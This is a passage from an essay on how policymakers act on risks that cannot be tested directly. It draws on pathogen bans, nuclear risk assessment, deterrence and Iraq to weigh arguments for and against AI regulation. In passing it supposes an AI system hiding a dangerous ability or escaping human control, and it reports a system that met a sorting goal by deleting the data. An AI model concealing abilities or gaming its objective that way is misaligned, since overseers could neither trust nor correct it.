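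The ban's critics also rely on a forecast. ASM (2026), a society of microbiologists, says the ban will impede the country's response to future outbreaks, a claim nobody can check before the ban takes effect. Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter rules, told *Science* that the new rules could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

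### Applying this to AI

Health officials have a record of past pandemics, including influenza pandemics about every 30 years over the last century, while AI forecasters have no such record. But President Ford could not tell from the pandemic record whether the Fort Dix virus would spread, and officials had to begin preparing before they knew. The lack of past AI catastrophes is likewise a poor reason to refuse all preparation until researchers understand the systems involved.

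Neustadt and Fineberg's advice to separate making a vaccine from injecting it suggests a similar approach to AI. A legislature could now fund inspectors and require developers to report incidents, and state in advance which test result or incident would trigger stricter measures, such as licensing. This works only if somebody notices the trigger in time. A second flu outbreak would have put people in hospital while there was still time to vaccinate others. If an AI system could hide a dangerous ability, or cause irreversible harm within days, the government would have to set the trigger earlier and accept more false alarms.

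An AI developer who multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards should also have to show that the safeguards fail independently. Drugs and quarantine do not, because both fail when a worker doesn't notice an exposure. Anyone who supports the ban on pathogen experiments but demands a proven probability of catastrophe before restricting AI needs to explain why they treat the two differently. One possible reason is that viruses have already escaped from laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) lists three SARS outbreaks that began that way, in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing.

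The ban does not cover purely computational work, even software that designs new pathogens, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concerns. Producing such a pathogen still takes laboratory skill. Researchers can test in advance how much AI helps with that, and they have begun to do so in a randomised trial with novices.

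## How nuclear policy acts on events that have not happened

Health officials could study earlier pandemics, but nobody had exploded an atomic bomb before 1945, and there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Governments still had to decide whether to test bombs, license reactors, limit radiation and rely on nuclear weapons for defence, and they applied very different standards of evidence to these decisions.

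### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

By 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, had considered whether an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. The only direct test was to explode a bomb, which might cause the disaster.

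The physicists calculated instead. Three of them wrote up the argument in 1946, a year after the first test, so it may differ in detail from the reasoning they relied on at the time. A fire spreads only if it produces energy faster than it loses it, and very hot air loses energy as radiation, which escapes without heating the nitrogen. The physicists compared the rates of energy production and loss at each temperature. When they did not know a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed every sufficiently energetic collision between nitrogen nuclei would cause fusion.

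Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was enormous at lower temperatures but shrank to a factor of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. A bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature, which would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The first bomb contained about six kilograms. The physicists admitted that a more complicated kind of burning remained a distant possibility, and recommended further work.

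Rudner had wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be, and Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, apparently had an answer. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1959 article in which Compton says he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the chance turned out to be slightly less. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a three-in-a-million chance amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

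But the physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the 1946 analysis that would yield such a probability. Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, thought Compton had made the figure up. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities" and that "it is simply impossible."

Bethe was right about the physics, but physicists can make mistakes, so it helped that they could check parts of the argument against other evidence. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reposted in 2020, Bethe compared the bomb with ordinary stars. Their centres are much hotter than the material around an exploding bomb, so he concluded that nuclear reactions would be less frequent in that material. Later experiments also suggested that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the 1946 calculation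 assumed.

Kent's main complaint was that physicists had never agreed on how improbable a catastrophe must be before they go ahead with an experiment. Around 2000, one group assessed whether a new particle collider might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They reasoned that cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. On some of their assumptions, this showed only that the risk was below about 1 in 10,000, which they called "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, a risk that large would mean 600,000 expected deaths. The group dropped the phrase after Kent objected. The figure was an upper bound, so the true risk could have been zero, but the bound alone was not reassuring.

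### Reactor accidents and fault trees

A 1957 study for the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, found that a reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The commission replied that such an accident was extremely improbable, but had trouble saying how improbable. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, describes two attempts in the 1960s to estimate the probability. One contractor could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. Another method gave estimates between one accident in 100 million years and one in ten quadrillion years, and the regulators considered it useless.

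Engineers then adopted the fault tree, a diagram that starts with an accident and works back through the failures that could cause it. They multiply probabilities where several parts must all fail, and roughly add them where any one failure is enough. In an example from Schematex's *Fault-tree minimal cut sets*, a system stops only if two pumps both fail. If each fails 1% of the time, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If a reactor's core melts only when a pipe leaks and both pumps then fail, and a pipe leaks once in 100 years, the engineers would expect a meltdown once in a million years.

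This calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a flood, the chance of losing both is 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009, or about 1 in 925, which makes a meltdown about eleven times as likely. A shared manufacturing defect had already disabled the emergency shutdown relays at a West German reactor, but General Electric still put the odds of one type of shutdown failure at less than one in 400 trillion. Other experts' estimates ranged from one in 100 to one in 10,000.

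In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission hired Norman Rasmussen, an MIT nuclear engineer, to estimate the overall risk of reactor accidents. Its leaders hoped he would confirm the usual figure of one in a million per reactor per year. His draft put the chance of a meltdown at one in 17,000, but found that the consequences would usually be small. The greatest risks came from small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause, which regulators had paid less attention to than large pipe breaks.

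When the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) released the final report in 1975, it gave the public a more comforting account. Its press release said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. This compared well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, with the uncertain results of a new method.

After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure he had greatly understated the uncertainty. He had little data on some failures and could not properly quantify failures that shared a cause. He had also left out operators' ability to improvise, which would lower the real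 risk. The group still wanted the NRC to use fault trees more, especially to compare designs and find weak points. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted these findings, withdrew its endorsement of his executive summary and stopped treating his overall risk figure as reliable.

Within days, both sides were arguing on television about what this meant, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. John Taylor, an executive at the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, pointed to more than twenty years without a death from a nuclear accident at a power plant. Henry Kendall, a physicist and prominent critic, said that nobody could now rule out that reactors were unsafe, though he admitted that this "may not even be true". Neither point settles much. American plants had run for roughly 400 reactor-years. The chance of no meltdown in that time is 98% if the rate is one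 in 17,000 per reactor-year, and 67% if it is one in 1,000, so the clean record favoured the lower rate by a factor of only about 1.5.

Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had warned about this combination of a small leak and human error. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, the accident saved the report, and official inquiries called for more risk assessment of this kind. But the accident vindicated only the team's list of weak points, not its overall probability. At the estimated rate of one meltdown per 17,000 reactor-years, the chance of one in the first 400 reactor-years was only about 2%.

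Such figures can now be checked against more experience. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five cases of core damage in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. A typical calculated rate of one in 10,000 implies about one case, though at that rate three or more would still occur by chance between 8% and 19% of the time. The record of large radioactive releases fits the calculated rate less well. That rate implies about 0.1 releases, and there were at least two, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, which would happen by chance at most about 1% of the time. However, the calculation did not cover Chernobyl's Soviet design, and Fukushima alone would be less surprising.

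Estimating the risk from past accidents instead of component failures can also mislead, because a single accident can account for most of the damage. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) compiled 174 nuclear accidents and found that Fukushima caused nearly 60% of the total damage. The same estimate made in 2010, before Fukushima, would have left out most of that total.

### Radiation too weak to study

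Large doses of radiation cause cancer. The linear no-threshold model assumes that the extra risk is proportional to the dose down to zero. Under this assumption, a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk, and no dose is completely safe. The evidence comes largely from survivors of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many of whom received much larger doses than regulators allow.

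Weinberg used mutations in mice to show why nobody can directly test the effects of low doses of radiation, and studies of people are harder still. A person's chance of dying of cancer is already about 20%. By a common estimate, 100 millirems, the yearly US limit for a member of the public, adds 0.005 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would have to follow two groups of about a billion people each for their whole lives.

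Some research has narrowed the gap. David Richardson and colleagues (2023) followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States and found that cancer deaths rose with accumulated dose, even below 10,000 millirems. But 10,000 millirems is still 100 times the yearly public limit. At lower doses, cells may repair all the damage, so that the model overestimates the risk, or each unit of radiation may do more harm than the model predicts.

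US regulators use the model to justify both legal dose limits and a rule, known as ALARA, that companies must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA and to adopt "science-based radiation limits". *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC has proposed to drop ALARA but keep the dose limits, with stricter precautions for workers whose doses approach them. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. The NRC said in July that it expected to finish its rules within months, and in late August it was still preparing to abandon ALARA, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026).

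Critics of ALARA argue that it has made nuclear power needlessly expensive, because a company can face pressure to keep reducing doses for as long as it can afford to. Suppose a plant spends $10 million on shielding that spares 1,000 workers 100 millirems each. Even if the linear model is right, the shielding prevents 0.05 deaths, at a cost of $200 million per life saved. If the workers' exposure was already below a safe threshold, it prevents none. Making nuclear power more expensive can also lead to deaths if utilities burn coal instead, because coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting Chernobyl.

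This is a strong argument against careless use of ALARA, although the word "reasonably" should already rule out such shielding. It is harder to say how much the principle adds to the cost of nuclear power, since construction delays and interest payments also add a great deal. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, does not expect major changes at existing large reactors, though he thinks companies designing smaller ones could move faster.

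The absence of detected harm is a weak reason to drop ALARA. The NRC says its limits are well below the doses associated with health effects. But Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, notes that at low doses it is hard to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer. If an effect would take a study of a billion people to detect, failing to find it is almost no evidence that it doesn't exist. The better reason to relax the rule is that the effect, if it exists, is small enough to weigh against the cost of preventing it.

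### Deterrence and luck

Nuclear deterrence is the claim that countries avoid nuclear war because they fear retaliation. The United States acts on this claim, and in 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years.

The main evidence that deterrence works is that the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have never fought a nuclear war. But they may have been lucky. Suppose one person thinks deterrence keeps the yearly chance of nuclear war at 0.1%, and another thinks the chance is 1%. The chance of getting through the 77 years since the first Soviet test in 1949 is 93% on the first view and 46% on the second, so the absence of war favours the first view by a factor of only two. Nor is it proof that deterrence kept the peace. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that memories of the Second World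 War and satisfaction with the postwar order would have kept the great powers at peace without nuclear weapons.

Near misses are also ambiguous evidence about whether luck or deterrence has prevented nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Someone who credits luck can point out that another officer might have passed the warning on, and someone who credits deterrence can answer that the officer's superiors would have had every reason to check before starting a war that would destroy their own country.

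Researchers could make this disagreement more testable by recording how many safeguards failed in each incident and how many remained. Lewis similarly urged that an independent body investigate minor reactor incidents, as investigators do in aviation. But governments keep many military incidents secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ones they know about are typical.

### The one percent doctrine and Iraq

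In late 2001 US officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response".

A 1% chance of an attack can justify action, but it doesn't justify treating the attack as certain. Someone who does so would accept sacrifices up to a hundred times larger than the risk warrants. The government sent the head of the CIA to question Pakistan's president, which took so little effort that it was worthwhile at either probability. The doctrine also contradicts itself when the response is dangerous. If a war to stop the scientists had a 1% chance of letting Pakistan's weapons fall into terrorists' hands, Cheney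 would have had to treat that as certain too.

Before invading Iraq, the US government made confident claims about the country's weapons rather than presenting the danger as a 1% chance. Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. In October the intelligence agencies reported with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, although the State Department's analysts doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, warned against waiting for a smoking gun that might be "a mushroom cloud".

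Rice's argument was weaker because inspections could test the claim before any attack. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and searched hundreds of sites. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said he needed months to finish the main remaining tasks. The government cut the inspections short by invading less than two weeks later.

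Officials had a reason to discount the inspectors' failure to find weapons, because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme from inspectors before 1991. But an empty search was still evidence against weapons, even if the possibility of concealment made it weaker evidence. Suppose an analyst was 80% sure that Iraq had weapons, and thought there was a 40% chance that it could hide them from such a search. After the search found nothing, the analyst should have been 62% sure. The US Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that analysts had instead tended to attribute missing evidence to Iraqi deception, without seriously considering that there might be nothing to find.

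American investigators found no weapons stockpiles after the invasion and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The war over this false alarm killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians and nearly 4,500 American troops, and directly cost the United States about $800 billion. Opponents of AI rules can fairly cite Iraq against anyone who proposes drastic measures because a danger might be hidden. Iraq is a much weaker argument against inspections, because the inspectors there were reaching the right conclusion.

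### Five standards in one field

| Claim | What people relied on instead of a direct test | Who had the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb could ignite the atmosphere | Established physics and pessimistic assumptions | Those who wanted to explode it |
| Reactors are safe enough | Fault trees, then operating experience | Mainly the companies that wanted licences |
| Low doses cause cancer | Extrapolation from higher doses | Those who wanted to assume a safe dose |
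| Deterrence prevents nuclear war | Theory and decades without one | In practice, its critics |
| Iraq had banned weapons | Past concealment and disputed intelligence | Iraq, which had to show that it had disarmed |

Some of these differences are reasonable. The UN required Iraq to account for weapons it had once possessed, and a company that profits from a reactor can be expected to pay for evidence that the reactor is safe. Others are hard to defend. Kent calculated that, to be as safe as radiation policy requires, a physics experiment could have at most about a 10⁻¹⁵ chance per year of destroying the world, even ignoring future generations. Compton's threshold was three billion times higher. The race against Nazi Germany might have justified some of that gap in 1942, but Germany had surrendered by the time of the first test.

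An official might reject the linear model of radiation risk because nobody has detected the cancers it predicts, but accept nuclear deterrence, although nobody has measured its effect either. That official needs to point to a relevant difference between the two. The official could say that nuclear war would be so destructive that even indirect evidence about how to prevent it is worth acting on. That is a good reason, but the official should then accept indirect evidence about other possible catastrophes, including those involving AI, and judge each proposed measure by its drawbacks and by how much of the risk it would remove.

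## Demands for proof made against AI rules

Opponents of AI rules ask for different kinds of proof. Some want a testable hypothesis before they will take catastrophe seriously. Others accept that the danger could be real but want stronger evidence before governments impose expensive or coercive rules, which is a much easier position to defend.

### A testable hypothesis

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) challenged people who fear an AI catastrophe: "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that AI was becoming dangerous, and complained that people usually replied that he couldn't prove a catastrophe wouldn't happen.

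That answer is bad because nobody can prove that anything is completely harmless. His question about warning signs is the most useful, since developers and regulators could answer it by agreeing in advance which test results would worry them.

But Andreessen does not hold his own forecasts to this standard. Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", as Fortune (2023) reported. A single harmless delay, such as holding up a cartoon generator for a week, would refute the literal claim. He may mean that slowing AI would cause more deaths than it prevented. That is possible, since AI could speed up medical research, but testing it would mean comparing our world with one in which AI had developed faster.

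The manifesto also claims that more technology can solve every material problem. No observation could refute this, because somebody might always find the missing solution later. Andreessen supports the claim with past successes such as the Green Revolution and indoor heating. Burton, in *Marc Andreessen's Turkey-Optimist Manifesto*, compares this reasoning to that of a turkey, which grows more confident in the farmer with every meal until the day he kills it. Past successes are a decent reason to expect benefits from AI, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people could control systems more capable than themselves.

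### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to send safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held developers liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

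Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose the bill. In passages that Casper and colleagues quote, the members said there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties, and called the bill's emphasis on hypothetical risks misplaced. They also warned that the bill could have unintended consequences for American competitiveness, also a hypothetical risk. But they allowed that the risks might justify such a precaution, and said only that current evidence suggested otherwise.

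Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill but agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", so he was not asking for evidence of harm that had already happened. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of how AI systems and their abilities were developing. This is easier to supply than evidence of past harm because researchers can carry it out before a disaster. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that he was working on this with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others. The result was the 2025 California report that accepts modelling as evidence.

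Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the most expensive models, regardless of use, while smaller ones "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The claim about smaller models is also a forecast, and he gave no evidence for it. If it is right, it is a better argument for a broader bill than for a veto. His complaint that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model was stronger, because it concerned the burden of the rules and did not depend on that forecast.

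### Marginal risk and costly commitments

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing tools make possible.

Casado is right that marginal risk matters. If terrorists have a 1% chance per decade of carrying out a particular attack without AI and a 1.2% chance with it, even a perfect AI rule would remove only the extra 0.2 percentage points. Crediting the rule with preventing the whole 1.2% would overstate its benefit sixfold.

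Marginal risk is less helpful when no existing tool poses the danger. A search engine cannot escape human control, so the marginal risk of losing control of an AI system is practically the whole risk. Marginal risk also depends on which tools count as existing. If each new model raises a risk by 10% over the previous model, every release may look tolerable, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high. Casper and colleagues point out that forecasts of future marginal risk are always partly speculative. A government that waits until it understands the risk could therefore wait indefinitely.

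The same standard should apply to the benefits of AI and the costs of regulation. A supporter of AI medicine should count only the cures that existing software would not have found, and an opponent of a new rule should count only the costs it adds beyond those of the laws companies already obey.

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors made the most defensible of these demands. They argued that if policymakers want "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. This follows from the action threshold if the policies being compared address possible losses of similar size. But a rule that costs a hundred times as much needs no stronger evidence if it prevents the same fraction of a loss a hundred times as large.

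Bommasani and his co-authors also proposed four milestones, including a taxonomy of risks and research on marginal risk. Casper and colleagues find these too vague because researchers have arguably already met them. For example, a public database of AI risks already offers a taxonomy. The demand would be more useful if it specified what evidence would be enough. It should also cover decisions not to regulate, since these can also be hard to reverse, as when a government lets a developer publish a model's weights.

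Demands for more evidence apply to present-day harms as well as speculative dangers. Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" and said there had not been "massive evidence" of such discrimination. Many sceptics of AI catastrophe want regulators to focus on present-day harms, including discrimination, instead.

### Improbable scenarios and existing laws

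The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued for years that people who predict AI catastrophe keep adding "one dubious assumption after another", as he put it in a passage that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). In 2026 Scott Alexander, who has written about isolated demands for rigor, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling most of the catastrophe scenarios "preposterous" and suggesting that bets should be about verifiable predictions.

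Pinker's longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), begins with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, an AI system kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes Pinker calling such odds "moods with decimal points". In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford also mocks the habit of making up a number when the question is too complicated.

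Pinker is right that a long chain of assumptions is less likely than it feels. If a story needs eight independent assumptions, each 70% likely, it has about a 6% chance of being true. But the threshold for taking many precautions is well below 6%. A detailed scenario can also be very unlikely even when the general outcome is not, just as a fatal car crash is much more likely than a fatal crash on one particular bend.

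Pinker also argues that intelligence is not a single power that can grow without limit. In his view, any system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that Pinker has repeatedly underestimated AI. In 2023 Pinker observed that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Later systems did much harder reasoning, and by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

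This is a good reason to trust Pinker less about what AI will be able to do, but much weaker evidence about whether a more capable system would harm anyone. The practical disagreement is also narrower than it seems from the argument. Robbins observes that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

Michael Lind argues in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026) that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. In his view, AI is a tool with separate uses in defence, commerce and medicine, so rules for AI as a whole make little sense. He also argues that lawmakers who rush will write bad rules. The 1976 swine flu campaign gives some support to his point about haste.

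The claim that existing laws are adequate is itself a forecast about threats that have not yet occurred. Many of those laws punish or compensate only after harm is done. If a company worth $50 billion causes a $1 trillion loss, victims can recover at most 5% of it, so the fear of lawsuits gives the company too little reason to be careful. Lind also claims support from Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, but in the post he quotes, she wrote that officials "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws".

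### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the most thorough case against using extinction forecasts in policy. They object only to governments relying on such forecasts, not to people making them.

Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from the records of a reference class, a group of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction caused by AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent system or would lose control of it.

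A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases, as with asteroids large enough to wipe out humanity. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, some forecasters assume that a system as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far shakier than the basis for the asteroid estimates, and it does not address loss of control.

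Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only guess, and even experts who spent months trying to persuade one another made guesses that differed by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an excellent record is not enough reason to trust such a guess. Skill at predicting elections would not make us believe a forecaster who said aliens were about to land, and a good record would not reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks.

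### How many forecasts it takes to expose an exaggeration

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster, who always gives the true probability, and a cautious one, who does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so the two disagree about only one event in a hundred, by less than a percentage point.

Forecasting competitions often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Across all events, the cautious forecaster's average score per forecast is worse by about 0.000025 on the logarithmic score and about 0.00000033 on the Brier score.

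Luck affects the scores far more than this gap does. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of *N* forecasts has a typical error of √(0.1/*N*). On the logarithmic score, *N* must be about 0.1/0.000025², or 160 million, for that error to be as small as the gap. The same calculation gives about 900 billion on the Brier score. They round these to a hundred million and a trillion.

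However, they assume that the two forecasters predict different events, so luck affects their scores independently. If both predict the same events, most of the luck cancels out, because their scores differ only when their forecasts do. The perfect forecaster would then have about a 95% chance of winning after roughly 100,000 forecasts, including around 1,000 for events with a true probability below 1%.

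| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The forecasters predict different events | about 100 million forecasts | about 1 trillion forecasts |
| The forecasters predict the same events | about 100,000 forecasts | about 100,000 forecasts |

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if the forecaster's estimates were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the problem when they call this kind of error "empirically undetectable".

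Their conclusion still holds for AI extinction, because nobody can find 300 independent events that resemble it. But it applies to low estimates too, since a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million has no better record of predicting such events than someone who puts it at 10%.

### Who must prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that people who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof and must justify their estimates. They reason that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They therefore discuss why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, for example because worried people tend to take up forecasting, and mostly leave aside why forecasters might underestimate it.

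The essay favours government policies that would help even if the risk of extinction from AI is negligible. But it also asserts that restricting AI development would probably increase that risk. A reader asked in the comments how this could be known if the forecasts are so unreliable. The question is fair, because the claim has no reference class, established theory or track record behind it either.

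*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives a fuller argument. It predicts that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to notice problems and fix them. It recommends that governments make society more resilient, and warns that confining powerful AI to a few companies would create single points of failure. Researchers can check parts of this argument, such as how quickly businesses adopt AI, which makes it an improvement on a bare assertion. But the claim that restrictions would increase the risk of extinction is still a forecast that nobody can test in time.

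In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson objects that their principle about freedom would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. He points out that governments regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities, though he admits that AI is more uncertain. Radiation limits would also fail the principle, since reasonable people reject the linear model behind them.

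Tokson also thinks forecasters can estimate the probability of extinction in steps, each with precedents. AI already beats people at chess. When one system was supposed to sort data quickly, it found that the fastest way was to delete it. Invasive species have wiped out native ones. These examples show that each step deserves attention, but they don't determine its probability. One forecaster might give the three steps probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20%, which multiply to 8%. Another might accept the same precedents but choose 30%, 10% and 1%, and get 0.03%.

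He also suggests that when probabilities are unknown, governments should choose the policy with the best worst case. This still requires some judgement of probability, because he applies it only when the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial". It also does not always favour rules. If a rule could let a more reckless country build dangerous AI first, extinction may be the worst case with or without the rule.

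Liberty justifies part of the asymmetry. A ban takes something from particular people now because of a harm that may never happen, and the government owes them a good explanation. But developers also impose risks on people who never agreed to them, and liberty is a weaker objection to rules that protect people from risks imposed by others than to rules that protect them from their own choices.

Lost freedom can count as part of the cost of a rule. In the earlier example, a measure that costs $1 billion and halves the risk of a $1 trillion loss is worthwhile if the probability of harm exceeds 0.2%. If society values the lost freedom at another $4 billion, the threshold rises to 1%. The higher threshold doesn't justify checking the probability estimate less carefully for errors in one direction than in the other. In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden of proof, but the jury still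 considers whether a defence witness might be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor should likewise examine reasons the risk might be underestimated, even if they want advocates of restrictions to make the case for them.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical new technology, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. He called extinction from AI a "distant possibility", like every other future people might imagine, and concluded that society should "take the plunge". In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander called this the safe uncertainty fallacy, the inference that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine.

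Alexander asks the reader to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but few people would find that reassuring. Even if killing us were only one of a hundred things the aliens might want, the risk would not necessarily be 1%, because the possibilities need not be equally likely.

History does not provide a neutral starting point either. A sceptic can say that humanity has survived every major invention so far, and Alexander can answer that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors. He reports that people in his circle call this exchange "reference class tennis", because each side can always return the other's comparison with one of its own.

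His own rule for complete uncertainty is also doubtful. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. But a person might know equally little about whether the aliens are traders, missionaries or killers, and if these exclude one another, they cannot each have a 50% chance. The rule fails for much the same reason as counting scenarios, since the answer depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Ignorance shows neither that AI is safe nor that the danger is high.

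The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls it baseless to say that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030, because nobody can specify the operations a machine would need to build a smarter one. Häggström (2026) replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that, by the same reasoning, nobody could expect any invention before knowing how to make it. Hattiangadi's objection is more persuasive against the 2030 date than against the possibility of smarter-than-human AI, since predicting a date requires evidence about how fast AI will improve.

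Narayanan and Kapoor never claim that uncertainty makes AI safe, so they avoid the plain version of the fallacy. But they come close to it when they ask for policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who questioned their forecast about restrictions also asked whether policies should work if the risk is high. A consistent approach to uncertainty would require policies to work in both cases.

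### Forecasts that opponents rely on

Many opponents of AI rules expect developers to find and fix problems as they appear. This has worked well in aviation, where investigators learn from accidents and near misses. It works less well if the early failures are invisible or the first serious one is irreversible. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded on its tenth launch in 1986 after nine successful flights. Even if every launch had a 10% chance of disaster, there would be a 39% chance of nine successes in a row. Anyone who relies on this approach should say which problems they expect people to notice first, and how much time there will be to respond.

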